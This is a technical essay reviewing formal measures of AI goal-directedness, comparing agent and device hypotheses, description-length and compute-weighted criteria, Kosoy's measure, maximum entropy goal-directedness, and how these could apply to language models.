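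Guessing uniformly among four actions gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.39 nats per step, or 34.7 nats for the 25 steps of running in circles. The agent hypotheses did worse, at 37.48. The device mixture did far better because it learns each context's rule as it goes. On the first visit to a context, it assigns each action a probability of one quarter. If the system has taken the same action on all n earlier visits, the mixture assigns that action a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). Going around a block of four cells for 25 steps would use four contexts six or seven times each and give a total of 18.08 nats, close to the reported 18.01.

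Guessing at random would give a loss of 138.6 nats on the 100 random moves, lower than either family's. Calling the triangle a device at odds of 12 to 1 is therefore misleading. "Choose at random" is a very short program, and it would have been the most probable hypothesis if the experiment had included it separately.

The result for following walls has a similar limitation. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the odds of 110 billion to 1 only show that the triangle was not heading for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that the rule of turning whenever a wall is in front removes the temptation. That goal would probably have lost too, since it does not favor any one open direction over the others.

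On the last path, the triangle first heads for the magenta balloon and then turns toward the green one. The agent hypotheses for this path allow a change of goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without this one modeling decision, the agent family scores 92.14 nats instead of 30.30, and odds of 700 trillion to 1 for an agent become about a trillion to 1 for a device. Allowing a change of goal is reasonable because people change their minds, but the device hypotheses don't allow a corresponding change of rules partway.

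### How much simplicity the experimenters supplied

Picking out one of four balloons takes 2 bits. A complete rule for a device assigns one of four actions to each of 24 contexts, so picking out one of the 4²⁴ deterministic rules takes 48 bits. A device can take fewer than 48 bits, since the formula adds none for contexts the system never enters, but the comparison is still uneven because the experimenters had already excluded every goal except the four they put on the grid.

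A longer list of possible goals would reduce the agent's lead. Suppose that any of 400 cells could have been the goal, all equally likely, and that none of the others fits the straight path. The lead then falls from 6.85 nats to about 2.2, and the odds fall from 940 to 1 to about 9 to 1. With about 3,800 possible goals, the odds would be even.

The experiment also gave the agents a map and a planner without counting either toward their complexity. A device that sees only one cell ahead cannot find its way through a corridor to a distant balloon, so the experiment partly measures the value of a map. If the complexity of each family's machinery counted against it, the agent family would need a much longer record to overcome the penalty. One can defend the setup on the ground that the observer knows the grid and would naturally think of the balloons first. Orseau and colleagues call their definition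 of agency relative and say that the probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

A known map also stops the observer from using ascribed beliefs to explain what goals should explain. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) studies what happens when the observer may choose both beliefs and goals. The observer ascribes to a system an imagined environment and a signal of success, and the ascription is permissible if the system's behavior is the best way to achieve success in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible ascription. For any deterministic system, there is an environment in which any departure from its actual behavior makes success permanently impossible. This is Dewey's construction again, but with the policy encoded in the system's ascribed beliefs.

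McGregor, who also worked on the 2018 paper, and his co-authors present this result as a challenge to the Bayesian test, because it means that agents as a class have no distinctive behavior to detect. Weighting by length answers part of the challenge. An environment that punishes every departure from a policy is as long as the policy, like Dewey's utility function, so the agent description gains nothing over the device description. But this works only if the length of the beliefs counts, and in the gridworld experiments the planner's map added nothing to the length. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework provides no way to rank one ascription above another.

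*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a check that a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs should, and that its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This check can reject a particular combination of beliefs and goal. If several combinations pass, choosing among them again requires a criterion such as description length.

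### What a test on a language model would need

The test first requires a fair set of devices. If the only device were the complete list of weights, almost any goal with some predictive value would beat it on any ordinary amount of text. It makes more sense to build both devices and agents from the base model. A device would then be the base model plus an instruction or a small change to its weights, and an agent would be the base model tilted by a reward. For a single answer, such as one in French, the two descriptions can be equivalent and almost equally long, so Bayes' rule would barely change the observer's initial opinion. Only tasks that require the model to plan over many steps could distinguish the two.

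The experimenters would have to fix a list of goals, or a language for describing them, before seeing the model's behavior. A 50-character goal takes 400 bits as plain text, compared with 2 bits for a balloon, so it would have to reduce the number of bits needed to predict the model's output by at least 400.

The planner would have to change as well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every departure from the best token takes nearly 17 bits to encode, although most good answers have thousands of equally good wordings. Tilting the base model avoids this problem because it preserves the relative odds of those wordings, but it does not solve the harder problem of finding which next word best serves a distant goal. A computer can calculate the best move exactly for every cell of the grid, but nobody can do the same for a conversation. A test would therefore depend on an approximate planner,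 and a bad one could make a purposeful model look like a device.

A language model's beliefs are harder to pin down than those of an agent on a grid. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An observer who could ascribe new beliefs after every sentence could make any goal fit the model's behavior. A version of the rule for switching goals could penalize such changes. If there are 1,000 possible characters, a change of character at the thousandth token would add about 20 bits to the description, which the new character would have to offset through better predictions. The observer must also decide where the system ends. Abel and colleagues cite the example of a learning algorithm whose boundary may or may not include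 its random number generator, and the same question arises about a language model's prompt.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the 2018 method had been tested only in small gridworlds, and they tried a related approach on a language model. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of obtaining that policy by choosing a reward at random and optimizing for it, divided by the probability of obtaining it by choosing a policy at random. They estimate this ratio with a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies produced each way, which avoids having to list goals and solve for each one. In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which optimized policies did less often.

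For the language model, LLaMA-2-7B, two kinds of fine-tuning took the place of rewards. Some copies learned from every token of a text, and others from only one or ten tokens picked at random. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity learned to tell them apart on one set of mathematics problems and could still do so on another, with an accuracy above 70% for the copies trained on every token. The two kinds of fine-tuning were meant to mirror the difference between rewards spread over many situations and rewards concentrated in a few, which demand more foresight. The correspondence is loose, because a copy that learns from one random token per text is still trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require any more planning. The classifier therefore detects how a model was trained, without comparing the length of a goal with the length of the behavior that the goal would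 explain.

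## Why description length must be combined with computing cost

To pass the simplicity test, a policy needs a reward that is much shorter than the behavior it explains. If only length counts, no policy can pass, because a reward, an environment and a planner together are already a program for the behavior.

### The planner bound

Let U be a reward, E an environment (a rule for how the world responds to each action), and π the best policy for U in E.

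1. Take the shortest programs for U and E, which are K(U) and K(E) bits long.
2. Add a planner that simulates E under every possible plan, scores the results with U, and returns the next action of the best plan. It settles ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Its length, c, is the same for every U and E.
3. The combined program returns π's action in every situation, so K(π) is at most K(U) + K(E) + c.

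The same argument works for any planner a computer can run, including one that makes mistakes. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proved a version of the bound while looking for ways to measure task difficulty. That version adds a term for the number of steps the planner looks ahead, but a number like one million takes only about 20 bits to write down.

The simplicity test adds the planner's length to the reward's before comparing the total with the policy's length. The reward, environment and planner together always take at least as many bits as the policy, give or take a small constant, so ascribing a goal never shortens the description. If the observer already knows the environment and doesn't count the planner, the reward can be shorter than the policy, but by no more than a constant c, which might be a few thousand bits.

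The bound holds in only one direction. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of an environment that shows the agent an incompressible sequence of symbols and rewards it for copying them. The environment's K is very large, but the best policy can be written in one line.

### Tic-tac-toe

Michele Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020) starts from Rohin Shah's comparison of two tic-tac-toe players that make the same moves. One uses minimax, which searches all possible continuations and assumes that each side makes its best move. The other looks up each position in a table. Campolo suggests that a reward function with a short description is a sign of goal-directedness, because "exit the maze" describes good behavior in mazes of any size, while a typical lookup table has no description shorter than itself.

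A table of good moves can be compressed more than a typical table. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, and the game is still in progress in 4,520 of them. At 4 bits per move, the table takes 18,080 bits. A minimax program might take 400 characters, or 3,200 bits. If someone used minimax to fill in the table, that program plus a short loop will print it, so the table's K is also only a little over 3,200 bits. The player that looks up moves in the table and the player that runs minimax have the same policy, and we cannot use K to tell them apart.

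The two players differ in how much they compute. Minimax examines about 550,000 positions before its first move, while the other player reads one entry. A commenter on Campolo's post made this point about search in general, saying that it is algorithmically simpler than a direct rule but slower to run.

The commenter also imagined a chess system like AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. Its training code takes 50,000 bytes, its trained network a billion bytes, and its test for checkmate 100 bytes. Since the training code can produce the network, the network's K is at most about 50,000 bytes, even if training takes a year. The size of a trained network therefore doesn't show that its behavior is complex. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero to argue that K misses something important. They note that the rules and the learning algorithm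 are simple, but find it implausible that the large resulting model has learned almost nothing.

A policy can still be much longer than its reward if the reward leaves many choices open. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw between perfect players, so picking one at random adds 3.2 bits to a policy table. Random choices between equally good moves in thousands of positions would add thousands of bits to K(π), but the goal would explain none of them, so a good measure has to exclude the resulting gap.

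### Charging for computing time

One measure that counts computation, Leonid Levin's Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Hernández-Orallo notes that the planner bound fails for Kt. In chess, for example, someone who knows the rules and the opponent's moves still needs a great deal of computation to find the quickest win. A speed prior applies the same idea to probabilities. In a common version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets a weight of 2^−ℓ/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does.

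If examining a position or finding a table entry takes 100 steps, the two tic-tac-toe players compare as follows.

| Player | Length in bits | Steps for first move | Length + log₂(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 18,080 | 100 | 18,087 |
| Minimax | 3,200 | 55 million | 3,226 |

Minimax still has a far lower Kt than the table, because doing 550,000 times as much computation adds only 19 bits. Even an exhaustive search through the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess would add only about 400 bits. Kt therefore allows only a small gap between a reward and its best policy. The table would have the lower total only if each doubling of running time added more than about 780 bits.

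A stricter approach excludes every program that exceeds a time limit. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives the formula that Finzi and colleagues use for this. The time-bounded description length of some data is the smallest possible sum of a program's length and the bits needed to encode the data with its predictions, counting only programs that finish within time T. A limit of 10,000 steps per move excludes minimax, but a well-known list of eight rules, beginning with "complete a line if you can" and "block your opponent's line", is still shorter than the table. The list never loses and needs no search.

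A time limit makes it possible in principle to rule out shorter programs by running every program up to a given length until time runs out, but there are far too many programs to do this in practice.

Orseau and colleagues encountered a different problem when they considered a speed prior for their agents-versus-devices test. The prior penalizes devices for their running time but doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning. For example, the trivial reward "make the move that minimax would make" takes little more than 3,200 bits and incurs no time penalty, so it roughly ties with the device description at 3,226 bits. For a slower policy, the trivial reward would score better than the device description, and the test might classify almost everything as an agent.

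They suggest doubling the length penalty on rewards, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. The trivial reward then has a penalty of about 6,400 bits and clearly loses the comparison. "Get three in a row" might take 300 bits to describe for an observer who knows the rules, so its penalty is 600 bits and it wins.

Doubling is a crude fix because it depends on the length of the goal rather than the amount of planning. The rules, the search routine and the running time account for about 2,900 of the device's 3,226 bits. A player with a 5,000-bit goal would take 10,000 bits to describe as an agent and about 7,900 as a device, so it would be classified as a device however well it pursued the goal. Orseau and colleagues offered doubling only as an example. The devices in their experiments were too simple to contain a planner, so the planner bound never applied.

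Xu and Rivera also avoid the bound, because their comparison uses random policies, which give a compressible table no more weight than an incompressible one. They measure a reward's sparsity, the share of situations in which it is zero, instead of its simplicity. Sparsity is much easier to compute, but it can differ from description length. A reward for a thousand randomly chosen transitions out of a million is sparse but takes thousands of bits to write down. The reward "1 for every even-numbered transition" is dense but has a short description.

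### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that ignores arbitrary choices and rejects trivial rewards. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she defines the goal-directedness g of a policy π as

g(π) = max [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The maximum is over all utility functions U and all universal programming languages M. M represents the beliefs that the observer ascribes to the system. It defines a Solomonoff prior, which gives higher probability to environments with shorter programs in M. The minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. A policy therefore has a high g if, for some simple goal and simple beliefs, no simple policy does as well.

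Suppose π takes 50,000 bits to describe.

- A contrived utility function that rewards exact imitation of π also takes about 50,000 bits. Since π does at least as well as itself, the minimum is at most 50,000, and the difference is about zero.
- A utility function that is always zero takes only a few bits, but "always do nothing" does as well as π and is just as short. The difference is again about zero.
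- Suppose a goal and beliefs together take 2,000 bits, and no policy shorter than 30,000 bits does as well as π. Then g is at least 28,000. The other 20,000 bits of π may be style, errors or arbitrary choices, and they do not count.

Kosoy suggests thinking of g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

If a computer could run the planner, g would always be small, because a program combining the planner with U and M would be one of the policies over which the minimum is taken. That limit doesn't apply to this version of g because the Solomonoff prior, like K, is uncomputable. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, maximizes expected utility under this prior and has an infinite g. Computable policies can have arbitrarily large g, but the g of any one computable policy π is at most about K(π).

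A reader of the agenda pointed out that explicit planners are short, so under an uncomputable prior even a nearly perfect planner can have a low g. Suppose a computable approximation to AIXI improves as a number n increases, and set n to A(k, k), where A is the Ackermann function. This function grows so quickly that A(4, 4) has more digits than the universe has atoms, yet specifying k takes only about log k bits. The resulting planner would be nearly perfect, but its g would be at most about 2c + log k, where c is the length of the general algorithm. The argument is heuristic, but Kosoy accepted the point and described the unbounded version as only a "toy model".

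In another exchange, Kosoy observed that if utility depends on only a finite number of steps, the optimal policy has a finite description, which gives g an upper bound. The uncomputable prior therefore can't produce an infinite score for games that always end.

Kosoy would replace K with a measure, C, that also counts computing resources. C is a weighted sum of a program's length, the logarithm of its running time and the amount of memory it uses. It counts the resources used to run the policy separately from those used beforehand, which for a neural network means during training. The contrived utility function still gives a g of about zero, because checking whether an action matches π's requires running π, so the function takes as much time and memory as the policy.

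A real goal can do better because checking a result may be much easier than achieving it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of environments that an agent can only partly observe. Simulating them is fast, but finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

The penalties for time and memory determine how large g can get. A brute-force planner is still one of the policies in the minimum, so g can't exceed the planner's length plus its penalties. At one bit per doubling, the penalty for the time needed to search all of chess is about 400 bits. A search that follows one line of play at a time needs little memory, so the total might be a few thousand bits, compared with millions for the weights of a chess network. At a million bits per doubling, the upper limit on g rises to about 400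 million bits, and a trained network can have a lower total than the planner.

If the observer gives computation a low weight, the choice of programming language matters too. Kosoy notes that changing the language used to measure K changes the unbounded g by at most a constant, but that constant can easily exceed a gap of a few thousand bits. High weights produce gaps large enough to remain after a change of language, but the observer has to justify those weights.

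Xu and Rivera point out that computing g requires a search over all utility functions and all universal machines. They also state that random policies have a g near zero. Kosoy conjectures more generally that if a program turns coin tosses into policies, the average g of those policies is at most about the length of the program. If the conjecture is true, a huge random lookup table will typically have a low g despite its enormous K.

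### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes to measure how much better a purpose describes an agent than a procedure does. An agent's "telos" is the complexity of its behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function it optimizes, plus a constant for converting one form into the other. In the post's examples, a paperclip maximizer has an enormous telos, while a pocket calculator has almost none because the goal "give the right answer" is as complex as the procedure for calculating it.

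Description length alone would favor the always-zero utility function, because it is extremely short and every behavior optimizes it. The post therefore also counts the bits needed to pick out the agent's behavior from all the behaviors that optimize the same utility function. For the zero function, that number is nearly the full complexity of the behavior, so the telos falls to about zero.

However, subtracting the bits needed to specify the agent also removes most of the gap in other cases. Suppose an agent's behavior takes 50,000 bits to describe, its utility function takes 2,000, and the simplest optimizer of that function takes 2,500. Simple behaviors have most of the probability, so picking out this agent from all the optimizers takes roughly 50,000 − 2,500 = 47,500 bits. Its telos is then 50,000 − 2,000 − 47,500, or 500 bits. The complexity of the agent's own behavior cancels out,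 leaving the difference in length between the simplest optimizer and the utility function, which is very close to Kosoy's measure. If a computer can run the planner, the planner bound keeps this difference small.

Like Kosoy's unbounded version, the post avoids the bound by using Solomonoff's uncomputable probabilities to decide which actions are optimal. But it also requires the agent to be a computable program that optimizes its utility function exactly. For goals like those that give AIXI an infinite g, no computable program does this. A real paperclip maximizer would probably not qualify as an optimizer of paperclips, and the simplest utility function that it did optimize exactly might be contrived.

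If we accept approximate optimization instead, a short planner is enough, and the margin shrinks to the planner's length. The post infers from the paperclip maximizer's ability to respond to any challenge that its behavior is tremendously complex, but minimax also responds to everything its opponent does, and it takes 3,200 bits. The margin could still be large if both complexities included a penalty for computation, but it would then depend on how heavily computation is weighted, as Kosoy's bounded measure does.

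### Base models and fine-tuned models

The log-probability reward gives a base model a g of about zero, however heavily computation is weighted, because evaluating the reward requires running the model. A more promising candidate treats the model as a forecaster. Its action is the whole list of probabilities for the next token, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed in human text. This reward has a short description and takes little computation, and training acts as the planner.

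Suppose training a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If the training corpus doesn't count toward the description length, a program can recreate the model by rerunning the training code. If memory doesn't count either and each doubling of computing time adds one bit, the computation adds only 80 bits, so ascribing the forecasting goal saves almost nothing over that program. Storing the model's 112 billion bits of weights gives a lower total only if each doubling adds more than about 1.4 billion bits. If the penalty is proportional to the number of operations instead of logarithmic, the threshold is one bit for every nine trillion operations.

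If computation is weighted above that threshold, the model could count as extremely goal-directed in its forecasting, because matching its predictions would carry a large penalty while the reward would still be short to describe. Below the threshold, it would hardly count as goal-directed at all. The verdict therefore depends largely on how heavily computation is weighted against description length, and nobody has a principled way to set that weight.

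Existing measurements of fine-tuned models limit one part of g, Kosoy's minimum, which is the length of the shortest program that performs at least as well as the system. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call this length task complexity. They adapted Olmo3-32B to grade-school mathematics with a program of only 4,358 bits. Given the base model, a policy with the same score therefore can't have a g above 4,358 bits for the goal of solving such problems, and subtracting the length of the reward itself could leave almost nothing. The tuned model is much better at mathematics than the base model, but hardly any of the added description is evidence of a new goal.

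Vergara-Browne and colleagues also prove that access to a model can only lower a task's complexity. Without that access, the task's complexity is at most its conditional complexity plus the number of bits needed to encode the model. Encoding Olmo3-32B takes up to about 500 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. The conditional complexity does not determine where in this range the full complexity lies, so a model as a whole could have a high g even if fine-tuning added almost nothing to it.

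The amount of computation matters more for tasks that the base model almost never gets right. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is a good example, because a proposed route is easy to check. If the base model produces a correct route once in a billion attempts, a short program can keep sampling until the check succeeds. If each doubling of the number of attempts adds one bit, a billion attempts add only 30 bits, so a tuned model that succeeds on its first attempt has little advantage. With a limit of 1,000 attempts, the sampling program nearly always fails, and the shortest program that succeeds may have to store much of what the model learned in training. A large gap under such a limit would be better evidence of goal-directedness than a short log-ratio. However, the model that Razin and colleagues trained to prefer correct routes never produced one.

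### Whether a high score identifies the goal

A high g would mean that some simple goal accounts for much of a policy's complexity. Kosoy also conjectures that very goal-directed policies have nearly unique goals, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior alone does not reveal preferences. She doesn't expect unique goals for policies with a low g, and says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock.

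The formal version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* covers only an extreme case. It holds the beliefs fixed and considers a policy that is exactly AIXI for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. The conjecture is that the functions must be "locally equivalent", meaning that near any given history, U₁ equals a positive multiple of U₂ plus a constant.

A reader asked whether squaring a utility function would preserve the best policy and so refute the conjecture. Kosoy replied that squaring would change the expected values. For instance, a certain utility of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an expected utility of 0.5. After squaring, the gamble is better, because its expected utility is still 0.5 while the certain option's falls to 0.36.

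The reader's other suggestion was to change a utility function in places that the best policy never reaches, and this worked. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and gave a simple construction in which U₂ equals U₁ except after some action that the policy never takes, where U₂ is zero. The policy is still optimal for both functions, but they are not locally equivalent.

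She suggested several repairs, such as allowing utility to depend only on observations, comparing the two functions only on histories that the policy can produce, or requiring the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. Another reader found a problem with the restriction to observations. Suppose a light shows green k times before it first shows red, and the two utility functions are 1 − 2^−k and 1 − 3^−k. Under plausible assumptions about the prior, always pressing the same button is optimal for both, yet neither is a rescaled version of the other. That policy is very simple and has a low g, so the example doesn't show what happens when g is infinite. The reader suspected that the problem would remain in that case but had no example.

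An earlier version of Kosoy's conjecture would be more useful in practice, because it applied to policies with a finite g and allowed their goals to differ slightly. If a policy scored highly enough under two goals, the best policy for either goal would also be nearly optimal for the other. It would then matter little if an observer picked the wrong goal. Kosoy came to think that this formal statement was false too, but that some alternative might work.

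## Limiting what the reward may depend on

Penalizing computing time makes the simplicity test stricter, but the observer then has to decide how much to penalize each step of computation. MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude trivial rewards by limiting what a reward may depend on. A mouse's reward may depend on whether it gets the cheese, for example, but not on the moves it makes. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), does not use description length. Like Dennett, they ascribe a goal to the extent that it predicts behavior.

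### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure works as follows.

1. Draw a causal model, a diagram whose arrows lead from causes to effects. In the mouse example, the position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose the decision variables, which are the behavior to explain, and the target variables, which are what the goal might be about. Here the decision is the move and the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese. Then choose a utility function of the targets, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
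3. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. The resulting set covers every level of competence and assumes as little as possible about how the system behaves otherwise.
4. Pick the policy in this set that best predicts the system's behavior. The score is the average log-probability that it gives to the system's decisions, minus the average log-probability from guessing uniformly.

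When there is only one decision, the policies in step 3 are those of the noisy planner, and β is its rationality parameter instead of the weight of a KL penalty. For a mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor has β = log 2. It gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19 nats. This equals the KL divergence of 0.28 bits between the 80% mouse and the coin-tossing mouse. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has an infinite β and a score of 0.69 nats.

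A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable because the score reflects how unlikely the mouse is to get its results by accident. They note that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. The upper limit of the score is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. For twenty decisions with four options each, the limit is 27.7 nats, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

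Multiplying the utility function by a constant does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its goal had not changed. The score is zero for any target the system cannot influence, because every policy then achieves the same average utility and the most random of them is uniform guessing.

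If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score is the highest that any function of the targets achieves. Since scale doesn't matter, there are only three functions to try for the cheese: one that rewards getting it, one that penalizes getting it and one that does neither.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can influence a distant target only through some nearer variable, the score for the nearer variable is at least as high as the score for the target. This is because we can give each value of the nearer variable the average utility that follows from it without changing any policy's expected utility. An observer can therefore find evidence of long-term goals before the long-term outcomes occur, but may not be able to tell from the scores which of the two variables the system ultimately cares about.

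### Why the system's own actions are off limits

A system's situation and action are together the nearest variables, since every later effect depends on them. A utility function of both can therefore score at least as high as any function of the consequences. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the class of utility functions is expressive enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. Dewey's utility function is enough to produce that score.

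McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some environment and success condition. Their observer may invent the environment, but MEG takes it as given, so an observer using MEG can make the result trivial only through the choice of variables.

Much the same problem arises with language models, even though they are randomized. If the target is the model's own text, the utility function can be the log-probability the model assigns to each token, and the best predictor is the model itself. The score per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the model's average entropy. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an average entropy of 2 nats, the score is 11.5 − 2 = 9.5 nats. A program that repeats one word forever has zero entropy, so it would score 11.5 nats. MacDermott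 and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square upward. The reward is +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere.

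The experiments scored each policy in nats, once with the environment's actual reward and once with the reward over positions that best predicted the policy, which was found by training a small neural network. The first experiment varied how often the agent moved at random. The second used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Policy | Actual reward | Best reward found |
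|---|---|---|
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As expected, both scores fall as the agent makes more random moves. But the score for the actual reward is already very low when only 10% of moves are random, probably because of the way MEG models errors. Its noisy planner makes serious mistakes less often than harmless ones, while these agents are as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' planner, which errs at a constant rate, would fit these agents much better. The network can partly compensate by finding a reward that penalizes mistakes near the cliff less.

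When the goal is larger, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it. This explains the general fall in the score for the actual reward, though not the small rise from three squares to four. The other score stays above 32 because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts the policy's moves better than the actual reward does, and fewer policies do well on it. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one the policy was optimal for.

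With one goal square, the best reward the search found scores lower than the actual reward. This could not happen if the network could represent the actual reward and the search always found the best reward. The search improves the network in small steps and can get stuck, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound. They also point out that the observer has to run other policies in the environment, so a record of behavior is not enough to compute the measure.

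### Instrumental reward functions

Kosoy proposed a different restriction in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). An "instrumental reward function" depends only on the state of the environment, and a state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent could later observe under each possible course of action. If no experiment can distinguish two situations, they count as the same state and must have the same reward. The reward of a random mixture of states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

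Kosoy proves that this definition is equivalent to a more practical requirement that some experiment, certain to end, gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. The post's example is a paperclip maximizer that shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal. "Paperclips in the box" is an instrumental reward because the agent could check for them, even though it should usually keep the shutter closed.

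Dewey's utility function isn't instrumental if the agent's past actions left no trace, because no experiment could reveal them. Kosoy calls a reward "semi-instrumental" if it may also depend on the agent's record of its history, and notes that for any policy, it is easy to construct one that makes that policy optimal. Kosoy writes that being optimal for an instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition", but doesn't prove that it is.

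The restriction doesn't rule out the trivial reward when actions leave traces in the state. A chatbot can reread everything it has written in a conversation, so a reward for "the text so far is what this model would have written" depends only on the current state.

This limit also excludes some real goals. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that blocks a bullet with its own body. If a destroyed robot receives no further observations, all outcomes after its destruction count as a single state. An instrumental reward is then the same whether the client survives or dies anyway.

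### Comparison with a penalty on length

A penalty on length and a ban on rewarding the system's own actions disagree about several of the rewards discussed so far.

| Reward | Penalty on length | Ban on own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Dewey's utility function | Excludes it | Excludes it if actions leave no trace |
| A base model's log p | Excludes it | Excludes it |
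| The same log p, given the base model | Allows it | Excludes it |
| "Answer in French", given the base model | Allows it | Excludes it |
| Following an arbitrary winding route | Excludes it | Allows it |

For the last row, suppose a mouse follows a long route with arbitrary turns that never runs alongside itself. We can give the squares on the route steadily rising rewards and every other square a large penalty. If the run lasts exactly as long as the route, following it is the only optimal policy. This reward depends only on position, so the mouse can get the maximum MEG score, but specifying the reward takes a list of squares about as long as a list of the moves.

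The choice of target variables partly relies on an unstated assumption about which variables are simple or natural. Choosing among the three possible attitudes to the cheese takes less than two bits, whereas a reward over positions in CliffWorld can require 40 separate numbers, and a reward over whole histories has no such limit. Choosing a few coarse targets therefore keeps the reward short, but MEG doesn't count the length of the targets' definitions. "The footprints form exactly this pattern" is a yes-or-no variable, just like "the mouse got the cheese", although defining it could take thousands of bits. An observer who picks the cheese and ignores the footprints is therefore making that assumption.

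The rule that the reward may not depend on actions rests on a separate assumption, that goals concern effects on the world. Simplicity alone wouldn't justify the rule, since a reward for answering in French depends on actions and has a very short description.

The approaches also use different baselines. MEG compares a goal with random guessing, whereas the simplicity test compares it with the shortest direct description of the behavior. A mouse that always goes to the cheese in the one-step example has the maximum MEG score, but "go to the side with the cheese" is already a short rule, so ascribing a goal barely shortens the description. A working thermostat would also score well on MEG but remain a borderline case for the simplicity test. MEG is therefore better at measuring how strongly behavior favors an outcome than at deciding whether a system is more than a simple device.

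### Missing cheese, black holes and vague goals

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their criticism at MEG. In their first example, the grid contains no cheese, so random wandering does as well as any other behavior at getting cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent counts as goal-directed toward whatever it cannot influence.

MEG gives a score of zero here. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. The equal scores, however, show only that no behavior provides evidence of the goal. The objection is stronger for a mouse that searches eagerly for cheese that isn't there, because that mouse has the goal but also scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The same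 mouse could score well if it were tested across many grids, some of which contained cheese.

Another example replaces the cheese with a black hole that the mouse enters whichever way it goes. If the target is simply "the mouse ends up in the black hole", all policies do equally well and the score is again zero. If the target also includes the direction of approach, a mouse that always goes left can have a positive score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the verdict depends on how the observer describes the world, but the observer must state that description before calculating the score.

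These examples are part of a broader complaint that the measure doesn't distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by first measuring a model's relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as those abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 by building the tallest one its abilities allow. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. But the approach takes the goal from the instructions, so it measures how fully a model uses its abilities on an assigned task, not whether the model has goals of its own.

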